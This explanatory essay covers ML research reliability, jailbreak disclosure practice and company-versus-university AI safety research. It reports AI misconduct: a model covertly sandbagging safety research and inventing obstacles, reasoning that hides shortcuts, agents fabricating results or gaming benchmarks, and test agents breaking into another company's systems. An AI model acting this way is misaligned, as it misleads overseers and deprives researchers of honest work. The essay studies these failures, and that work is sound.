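Data leakage gives a model information during training or testing that it wouldn't have when making real predictions, so its score is too high. More prompts and more training runs won't reveal this error, because every run contains it.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that found leakage and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. One review of research on predicting legal decisions found problems in 156 of 171 papers. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the list's total a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of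 the studies sampled. The list can't show how common leakage is across science as a whole, though, because people are more likely to search where they already suspect a problem.

The simplest form of leakage is a missing or incomplete split between training and test data, for example when one scan of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set. In other cases an input reveals the answer. A model that predicts high blood pressure from a list of a patient's medicines may only have learned which pills treat it. Leakage also occurs when the test data don't represent the cases the claim covers, such as when a forecasting model is tested on years before its training data ends.

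Research on predicting civil wars shows how leakage can mislead a whole line of work. Papers in leading political science journals reported that complex machine-learning models predicted wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The historical records had gaps, which researchers filled with estimates based on the rest of the data. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps in the training and test data together. If an estimate of a country's missing income draws on records of whether war broke out, it can contain information about the outcome the model is meant to predict. Two other studies wrongly reused a filled-in dataset, and a fourth used inputs that served as proxies for the outcome.

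Kapoor and Narayanan went through the code, corrected the errors and reran the comparisons. In all four cases, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan want authors to fill in a "model info sheet" that argues, point by point, why their study has no leakage. That argument can still be wrong, so readers need the code to check it. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone discovered its leak.

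Safety studies can have the same kinds of leakage between training and test data. If a group trains a deception probe on one wording of a scenario and tests it on another, the probe may succeed by recognising the scenario rather than detecting deception. All versions of a scenario should therefore go in the same set, either training or test.

### Replication

Researchers can repeat an experiment by running the original code or by writing their own from the paper's description. Running the original code shows whether the authors reported its output correctly, but it also repeats any bugs. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore object to calling a result reproducible just because its code gives the same number twice. Writing new code is slower, but it can expose a bug or an important step that the paper left out. A replication on a closed model may also fail because the developer has changed the model.

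*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier attempts to reproduce published results. Raff rebuilt the methods of 255 papers without using the original code and reproduced about 63% of them. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of 15 that shared data alone.

Coakley and colleagues then used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among the experimental papers, the share with both code and data open rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. This estimate is much less certain than the sharing figures because it applies the success rates of Gundersen and colleagues to every conference and year. The 95% interval for six successes out of seven runs from 49% to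 97%.

Conference rules probably explain only part of the change. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and AAAI, IJCAI and ICML later did the same. But code sharing at NeurIPS rose by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 a year afterwards. Descriptions of computing hardware improved much faster after the checklist, by 11.7 points a year compared with 0.8 before. A checklist may work best for details that authors can add in a sentence. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete the checklist but only encourages them to submit their code.

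### What peer review catches

Referees seldom have time to rerun an experiment. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference received 21,575 valid main-track submissions, accepted 5,290 of them (24.5%), and needed 21,921 technical reviewers. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that submissions to CVPR rose 24% in one year.

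NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 it sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. In a repeat in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23%, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5%. The real committees did better than chance, but acceptance at a conference is only weak evidence that a result is correct.

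In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that conferences should make it easier to correct flawed papers after publication. Unlike journals, conferences have no editors who can force a retraction, and critics often have to publish on blogs or social media, where no independent expert checks the criticism. For example, a paper on privacy won an award at ICML in 2022, but Carlini and colleagues argued that its method was no more private than a naive baseline and that its proof assumed something stronger than the result it was meant to prove.

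Schaeffer and colleagues prefer the term "refutations" to "reproducibility" because an experiment can be repeatable and still support a misleading claim. For example, several papers had warned that AI models would rapidly get worse as they trained on text and images made by earlier models. Their experiments trained each new model only on the output of the previous one. When other researchers mixed in real data, as developers would, the models got little or no worse. Refutations can be wrong too, so Schaeffer and colleagues propose giving the criticised authors a part in the review.

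The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 and became an official part of NeurIPS in 2026, is the closest thing so far to the proposed track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces the change without mentioning the proposal, so it's unclear whether the proposal influenced it. The challenge is open to successful replications as well as failed ones. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the arrangement is an experiment. The journal TMLR must accept each paper first, and the papers don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. Their authors are due to present them in Sydney in December 2026.

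### AI agents as research assistants

Much of the work in a replication is installing old software and fixing errors, which AI agents can now often do. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents 39 tasks that required getting a paper's released code to run and answering questions about the output. The best agent completed all 39, and several others completed 38. The tasks used only code that was known to work, so these scores don't show what share of published code works.

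The same group ran a small randomised experiment with 20 papers. People who worked with an agent took less than half as long as people who worked alone. The real saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the solo sessions reached the three-hour limit before the person had finished.

Agents did much worse when they had to set up the whole experiment. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents one try each at 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers chose in advance a central result to reproduce, how close the agent had to get, and how much computing it could use.

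| What the authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code, though the data were public | 15% |

Each row covers only 33 or 34 papers, so the 95% interval for the 41% runs from about 26% to 58%. None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, and stronger ones would probably reproduce more papers. Nadgir and colleagues used both stronger models and easier tasks, so the two studies can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

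An agent's failure to reproduce a result is poor evidence that the paper is wrong. On average, failed attempts stopped after using only 29% of their computing budget. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

An agent can also report a number it never measured. To catch this, Salunkhe and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, audit every run. The auditor traces each reported number to the computation that produced it and checks that the agent used the right data and settings. If the logs are inconclusive, it recalculates the score from the saved outputs. A run scores zero if the agent copied the number from the paper or typed it into the code. Human graders who hadn't seen the auditor's scores largely agreed with it about which runs had succeeded (F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).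 Like any judge model, the auditor makes mistakes, so people still need to check a sample.

Asking an agent how confident it is doesn't help much. In repeated runs, the agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. Reading the logs was more useful because it revealed 20 tasks in the original benchmark that agents could pass by a shortcut, such as finding the answer in a saved file, and 15 with faults such as a wrong answer key.

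The largest trial of agents took place over 19 days in 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers accepted by ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%.

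Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and later checks showed that some of the supposed falsifications were wrong, so the 23% isn't an error rate for ICML papers. But the agents found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a program that trained its model with a different loss from the one in the paper. Several authors confirmed the problems and began correcting them.

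A safety group that uses agents for its own experiments has an extra reason to check their work, since OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The group can first have the agent reproduce a baseline result that the group knows and the agent can't look up. If the agent gets the baseline wrong, the group can find the mistake before spending money on the main experiment. Someone should also recalculate the main result from the raw replies, which takes an afternoon at most for a study of a few thousand prompts.

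## Reporting a failure to the developer and the public

Once a group has checked its result, it can usually publish a failure rate, such as how often a chatbot flatters its users, because the figure can't do much harm. A prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot needs more care. The developer may be able to block it, but until then anyone who reads the paper can use it.

### Whom to tell and how long to wait

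Security researchers who find a flaw in software customarily tell the company privately and agree on a date after which they will publish, usually about 90 days later. In 2023, for example, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI that they had got ChatGPT to output parts of its training data, and waited 90 days before publishing.

A report has to let the developer reproduce the failure. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends a standard form that covers the system, the time of the test, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. It also recommends that reports on chatbots include how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. A count such as 34 bad outputs in 200 attempts is more useful to a developer than one screenshot. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers need to know the exact version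 of the system and how the researcher accessed it, such as through a website, an API or another company's product.

Sexual images of children are an exception because possessing them, or submitting them as evidence, can be illegal whether they are real or synthetic. A researcher should ask the authorities how to report them.

Before reporting a failure, a group should try the prompts that caused it on other companies' models, because similar systems often share a flaw. If those models fail too, the group will probably have to tell each company itself, since Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

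### The risks of testing without permission

A researcher testing whether a chatbot will give harmful advice has to ask it for harmful advice, which often breaks the company's rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research on jailbreaks. Those terms allowed the companies to close a researcher's account or sue.

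Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing work. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Their paper withholds most other cases to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't tell how common suspensions are. Losing an account can also stop a researcher's other projects.

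Lawsuits are mostly a fear so far, and two American laws cause most of it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around technical protections on copyrighted work. Researchers who study ordinary software have faced action under the first law, and they sought an exemption from the second because it hampered their work. But Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues name no AI developer that has sued a safety researcher under either law. The closest case they give is OpenAI's defence against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, in which OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to get evidence.

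In 2023, a petitioner requested a copyright exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles to this research came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from Section 1201. In the known cases, researchers lost their accounts but did not lose lawsuits, which supports this view.

Fear can affect research even if nobody sues. The 2024 paper reports that some researchers chose milder attacks or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had decided to do such work. It may understate the problem because it excludes people who were put off entirely.

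A group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can't lose an account, but it must still follow the licence. Llama 2's licence, for example, ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's output in an intellectual-property lawsuit.

### Two safe harbours

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily offer two protections, a legal and a technical safe harbour. The signatories of an open letter in March 2024 made the same case. According to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI*, they argued that the public needs independent tests of widely used models, that company policies can prevent such tests, and that companies should offer basic protections and fairer access.

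Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and waives the terms that would forbid their tests. In return, researchers test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They also avoid disrupting the service or using other people's data. The company can't be the sole judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. The promise covers only civil claims, so prosecutors could still bring charges.

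The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts, and the paper describes two ways to provide it. A company could let universities and nonprofits vet researchers and give them access through the organisations' own API keys, with each organisation responsible for misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans in advance, and the company would check those plans before penalising a flagged account. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within a fixed time such as 30 days.

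Companies may object that attackers could claim to be researchers, but Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people do rather than who they say they are. A company can still take action against someone who sells a jailbreak or never reports it, because that person has broken the conditions.

This reply works well for the legal safe harbour, because a court looks at the conduct afterwards. It is weaker for the technical one, because an attacker may already have got what he wanted from the chatbot by the time anyone reviews his account. Registration and vetting reduce that risk, but they favour people at recognised institutions, and the artist whom Midjourney suspended might not have qualified. The researchers call for more evidence on these trade-offs.

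Developers' first responses were limited. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic research related to model safety", though the scope remained unclear. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed adversarial testing if researchers reported the harmful results. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered researchers comprehensive protection.

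In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that any of them can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms and promises not to sue, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections. The statement contains no explicit promise about suspended accounts. It also binds only the company that adopts it, so if a chatbot runs inside another firm's product, that firm could still object.

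Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 offers legal protection to researchers who acted in good faith "in our sole determination". Anthropic generally presumes good faith if researchers follow the rules, but it keeps the final say, which the 2024 proposal was meant to prevent. The policy covers Anthropic's software and infrastructure but not jailbreaks.

### How model flaws differ from software bugs

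Software security has had a system for coordinated disclosure since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University began taking reports of vulnerabilities. It contacts the affected companies, helps them agree on a publication date, and publishes an advisory once they have fixes, though no company can block publication indefinitely.

In 2025, 34 researchers, including Longpre and Appel, proposed a similar process for AI. Researchers who find a flaw would send a standard form to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to affected developers, the companies that build on their models and, where relevant, government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. The proposal also includes legal protection and rewards for reporting safety flaws as well as security flaws.

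Disclosure is harder with models than with ordinary software, partly because repairs are harder to verify. A software bug can often be reproduced every time, while a jailbreak may succeed on only one attempt in ten. If a developer tries such a jailbreak 20 times after a repair and it never works, the repair may have succeeded. But an unchanged model would also pass that test about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), so the developer would need more attempts to be confident.

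A repair may also block one wording of a jailbreak but not others. Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both can be right, since blocking a known class helps users even if attackers later find another. A sensible agreement would set a publication date in advance, because waiting for a complete fix could delay publication indefinitely.

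Choosing a publication date is even harder when several developers' systems share a flaw. If five developers need time to respond, the slowest one delays publication, and each additional recipient of the report could leak the method.

Reporting is also slow and confusing. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. The group built FLARE-AI, a free tool with six required fields, to send one report to many recipients. When it came out in July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). The group has tested prototypes with security researchers but hasn't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster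 repairs.

### What developers offer in 2026

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with programmes specifically for jailbreaks. The table combines their account with the companies' own rules.

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological threats | Reward of up to $35,000, by application | Researchers can't disclose even fixed jailbreaks without consent |
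| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid | Researchers agree the publication date with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biological threats | Top reward of $25,000 in the GPT-5.5 round, by application | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, other safety flaws | Safety Bug Bounty | No general jailbreaks without demonstrable safety or abuse impact |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a form for illegal content | No place to describe the method |
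| SpaceXAI | Email address | Outside the reward programme |
| Meta | None in its vulnerability programme | Jailbreaks excluded |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. That is a poor result for such a serious flaw, though one case can't show how the company treats reports in general.

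Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that researchers outside the reward programmes have nowhere safe to report jailbreaks for biological and similar weapons. That is slightly too strong, since Anthropic's May policy gives an email address for jailbreak reports. Their complaint about secrecy is better supported. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants need permission to disclose a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it, so a doctoral student who joined might be unable to describe her own finding in her thesis. Secrecy on this scale is avoidable, since Anthropic's cyber programme does not make participants agree to this and lets them tell other affected companies.

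### What the law and universities provide

The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. A later administration could change this policy, which doesn't clearly cover tests for bias or harmful advice and doesn't stop companies from suing. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but a jailbreak that has harmed nobody would rarely count as one.

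In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the document signalled that there would be no federal regulation for now. The promise covers evaluators that a company agrees to work with, so it does little to help a university group that tests a model uninvited.

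EU law mostly puts duties on companies. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a process for handling vulnerabilities. Neither duty guarantees that a researcher can test any chatbot safely. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer, because companies that sign it agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules.

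University procedures may not settle the matter either. Ethics boards protect people who take part in research, so a test without participants is often outside their remit, even if the result could help someone build a weapon. University lawyers can advise on a developer's terms of service, but neither they nor an ethics board can waive them. If developers let universities issue API keys, as the 2024 proposal suggests, each university would have to decide which tests it was willing to take responsibility for.

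### How much of an attack to publish

Researchers who favour restraint point out that a published attack reaches criminals as well as developers, and may work on models whose makers haven't heard of it. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks includes a score for how easily someone can find the jailbreak, along with scores for how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how easily someone can turn it into an attack. A public technique gets the full score for ease of discovery, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero. Publishing a flaw can therefore raise its severity rating even if the flaw hasn't changed. A report can also have consequences beyond a repair, as when Amazon researchers' findings preceded the withdrawal of Fable 5.

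One argument for openness is that a company assessing its own flaws in private can understate them or delay the repair, and a publication date makes both harder. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that disclosure made software companies release fixes much faster. Other researchers also need the details of an attack to check claims about it and test defences. If only a few people know how it works, everyone else has to trust their reported success rates, which can be badly wrong when a judge model scores the results.

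Strict secrecy can also backfire. Some researchers who won't sign a non-disclosure agreement post their jailbreaks on social media instead, where attackers may see them before the developer does.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a compromise. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs private, but could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a deadline had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. Gleave has an interest in better reporting channels because he runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, but the proposal is close to long-standing practice in software security.

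For a university paper, this would usually mean publishing the affected versions, the success rates and the general type of attack. The group could give the exact prompts to referees and to other researchers who agree to protect them. The paper would be less reproducible, because other readers couldn't repeat the experiment from it alone. Withholding a prompt seems justified when it produces instructions for a weapon, but not when it only makes a chatbot swear.

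The danger can also fall with time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that helps a model find a famous software flaw. It would have been serious before the flaw was public, but today it would score zero because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. A group can therefore withhold a method now and release it later.

Waiting for a repair before publishing makes less sense with an open-weight model. Its developer can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, so an attack on those copies may still work long after any agreed disclosure date.

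## How university and company safety work differ

The developers that receive reports of flaws also do their own safety research, with far more money and access than any university. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares company and university research using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and classes 1,178 of them as work on safety or reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

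### What each side publishes

Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. They did not count the shares of authors at institutions outside the sample, which reduced the totals by about two-fifths. After this adjustment, the universities had 438 safety papers, about an eighth of their output on generative AI, and the companies had 255, about a sixth of theirs.

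The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Across all generative AI papers, company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities.

A few famous papers can dominate citation totals, so these totals are a poor guide to a company's typical paper. The data omit about 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper, which would have raised the company's total for generative AI by nearly three-quarters.

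Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "sycophancy". They found them in 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
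| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

Universities gave medicine, misinformation and finance much more attention than companies did, even allowing for their larger output. The two differed little in their attention to flattery and persuasion. Companies gave relatively more attention to false statements and coding errors, which customers notice and complain about. The paper's claim that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployed systems is therefore fair, but it applies almost equally to universities.

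The figures of 6% and 4% may overstate the attention to risk, because only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research. The rest could be about using a model in a hospital or bank without examining what might go wrong. The figures could also be too low, because a keyword search misses papers that use different words.

The sample also leaves out Oxford, Tübingen and ETH Zurich, and its search terms favour papers on language models over papers on image classifiers. Language models classified the papers from their titles and abstracts.

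An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about training models with human feedback, 24% about interpretability, 13% about robustness and 11% about safety evaluations. Only one paper was about deliberately producing a failure in order to study it, and none was about the safety of many agents interacting.

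Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting both subjects, because neither did much for a company's reputation, regulatory compliance or products. They suggested that governments, philanthropists and universities might have to support the work. They were too pessimistic in at least one respect, since OpenAI soon published a large study of emergent misalignment in models it had misaligned on purpose.

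*Still a drop in the bucket*, a much broader count by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. The largest producers were Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. When ETO counted only articles in the most-cited tenth of their year, Carnegie Mellon came first. This is compatible with the companies' lead in total citations, because ETO's ranking counts an article with 13,000 citations the same as one that barely makes the top tenth.

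### How often they work together

Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between universities and the companies they studied. The 2026 conference census seems to contradict this. It lists Google DeepMind on 107 safety papers but as the lead on only 42, so people elsewhere led the other 65.

Part of the explanation is that the studies counted different institutions. Strauss and colleagues wouldn't count a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford as a link between the two groups they compared, because Oxford isn't one of their six universities. They also gave each author a single affiliation, so someone with posts at both Berkeley and Google counted for only one of them.

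The other part of the explanation is the difference in totals. The 65 Google DeepMind papers that others led are 61% of the company's total but less than 3% of the 2,328 papers in the census. Joint work can therefore be common at one company and still rare in the field, because universities write so many papers without a company. Some of the 65 may have had leaders at other companies or nonprofits.

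A larger study supports this reading. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) uses affiliations taken directly from 20,549 papers at two general AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. Of these, 1,919 papers, or 9%, had authors from both companies and academic institutions, and academics led most of them. The study covers all of AI, so the share for safety could be different.

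### Two failures that insiders found

On August 20, 2026, OpenAI first noticed that its GPT-6 Astra model was doing strangely poor work on safety research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's findings, one researcher made no progress for days on a project about sabotage by models, then progressed quickly after switching to another model. Staff saw Astra abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist.

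To test their suspicion, the researchers wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same on both.

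The researchers then removed some of the runs to see what accounted for the gap. It was 5 percentage points without open refusals, and still 4.7 without runs in which the model's written reasoning showed an intention to withhold help secretly. When they also removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. This suggests that the doubts mattered, but the tasks that raise doubts may also differ in other ways. Stronger evidence of excessive caution comes from a direct experiment, in which instructing Astra to be careful increased the gap by half.

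OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes a simpler explanation from OpenAI's Marcus Williams, that the model treats some of these tasks as suspect but avoids refusing openly. Even so, covert underperformance can slow safety research and make researchers think that a sound method has failed.

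A university could have run the paired coding test through an API, since it uses the same design as sycophancy studies that change one line of a prompt. But OpenAI could also search its employees' ordinary work, where the model's reasoning showed that it had decided to secretly withhold help in 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of capabilities tasks. An outside group with 2,000 tasks of each kind would expect about five cases in the safety tasks and two in the capabilities tasks, too few to tell the rates apart.

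OpenAI also tested copies of Astra saved during training and found that the gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One of the automatic graders used in training sometimes rated secretly reduced help above both open refusal and full help. Subtracting the weight changes associated with one fine-tuning dataset closed the gap. Neither result identified the cause, but this kind of search requires the saved copies and training data.

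Google's report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A researcher who read only the reasoning would have thought that training had greatly improved the model.

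Few outsiders would have known about this error if Google hadn't reported it. Google could discover the problem in a frontier model, but it has little reason to repeat a training run on that scale just to measure a mistake. Universities are better placed to find out how general the problem is. They could now train small open models with and without the penalty, repeat each run with several seeds, and vary the penalty's strength.

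### Different working conditions

A university study usually aims to produce a finding that other researchers can use. A company's safety team often needs to answer a narrower question, such as whether a model is ready for release, and can act on the answer without knowing what causes the model's behavior. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set and at truthfully describing what it had done.

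A university cannot stop a company from releasing a system. Buolamwini and Gebru could only publish their audit of face-analysis programs and hope that the companies would respond. A company that finds a problem in its own system can act before any customer encounters the problem, if its managers choose to.

University and company researchers both face deadline pressure. A doctoral student who misses a conference deadline can submit to another conference a few months later, while a safety team that needs more time may delay a product. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes press reports from April 2025 that OpenAI employees were worried about the pace of releases and lacked time to complete tests properly. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that launch dates don't always take priority.

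Companies also have more reasons to keep results secret. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing a safety technique may help competitors build better products or help attackers defeat it. Some findings have implications for national security, and some stay unpublished because nobody wants to spend weeks writing them up. Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that this may have been deliberate. A count of published papers therefore doesn't show whether a company is ignoring a subject or studying it privately.

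Finally, companies often publish results in a system card or blog post without outside review. Conference review is a weak check, but it puts a paper in front of people who don't work for its authors' employer. Readers can at least check the authors' affiliations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* marks a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half its authors work at such companies. A university-published paper with two company authors out of four therefore gets no asterisk.

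### Can companies grade themselves?

Companies arguably do the most relevant safety research, because they can study the newest models before release, see how millions of people use them, and change the training when something goes wrong. Training with human feedback began partly as safety research and now shapes most chatbots. Companies sometimes publish results that make them look bad, as OpenAI did with Astra, and they have business reasons to prevent failures that would drive customers away.

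Those reasons are weaker when a failure is profitable or hard for customers to see. If flattery makes people return to a chatbot, a company that measures the harm from flattery may create evidence for a lawsuit and an argument for changes that would make the chatbot less popular. Strauss and colleagues argue that this is why companies rarely share detailed usage records. The evidence is mostly circumstantial, since outsiders can't count the studies a company decided not to do.

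At a 2024 workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton, Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports her view that this produces biased evaluations that may not apply beyond the settings tested. Her criticism applies to IBM's test of its own face-analysis program, which left out the less confident answers.

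OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots.

An outside review can be useful even when it reaches the same conclusion as the company. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The reason matters a great deal for the next, more capable model, and someone who read only Anthropic's report could have missed it.

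Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), including Stephen Casper of MIT, write that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. The best arrangement would give independent evaluators the access a company's own researchers have, and in autumn 2026 two companies tried to provide something close to this.

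### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September, as details came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic made a similar promise. Evaluators who work inside a company with such access are called embedded evaluators.

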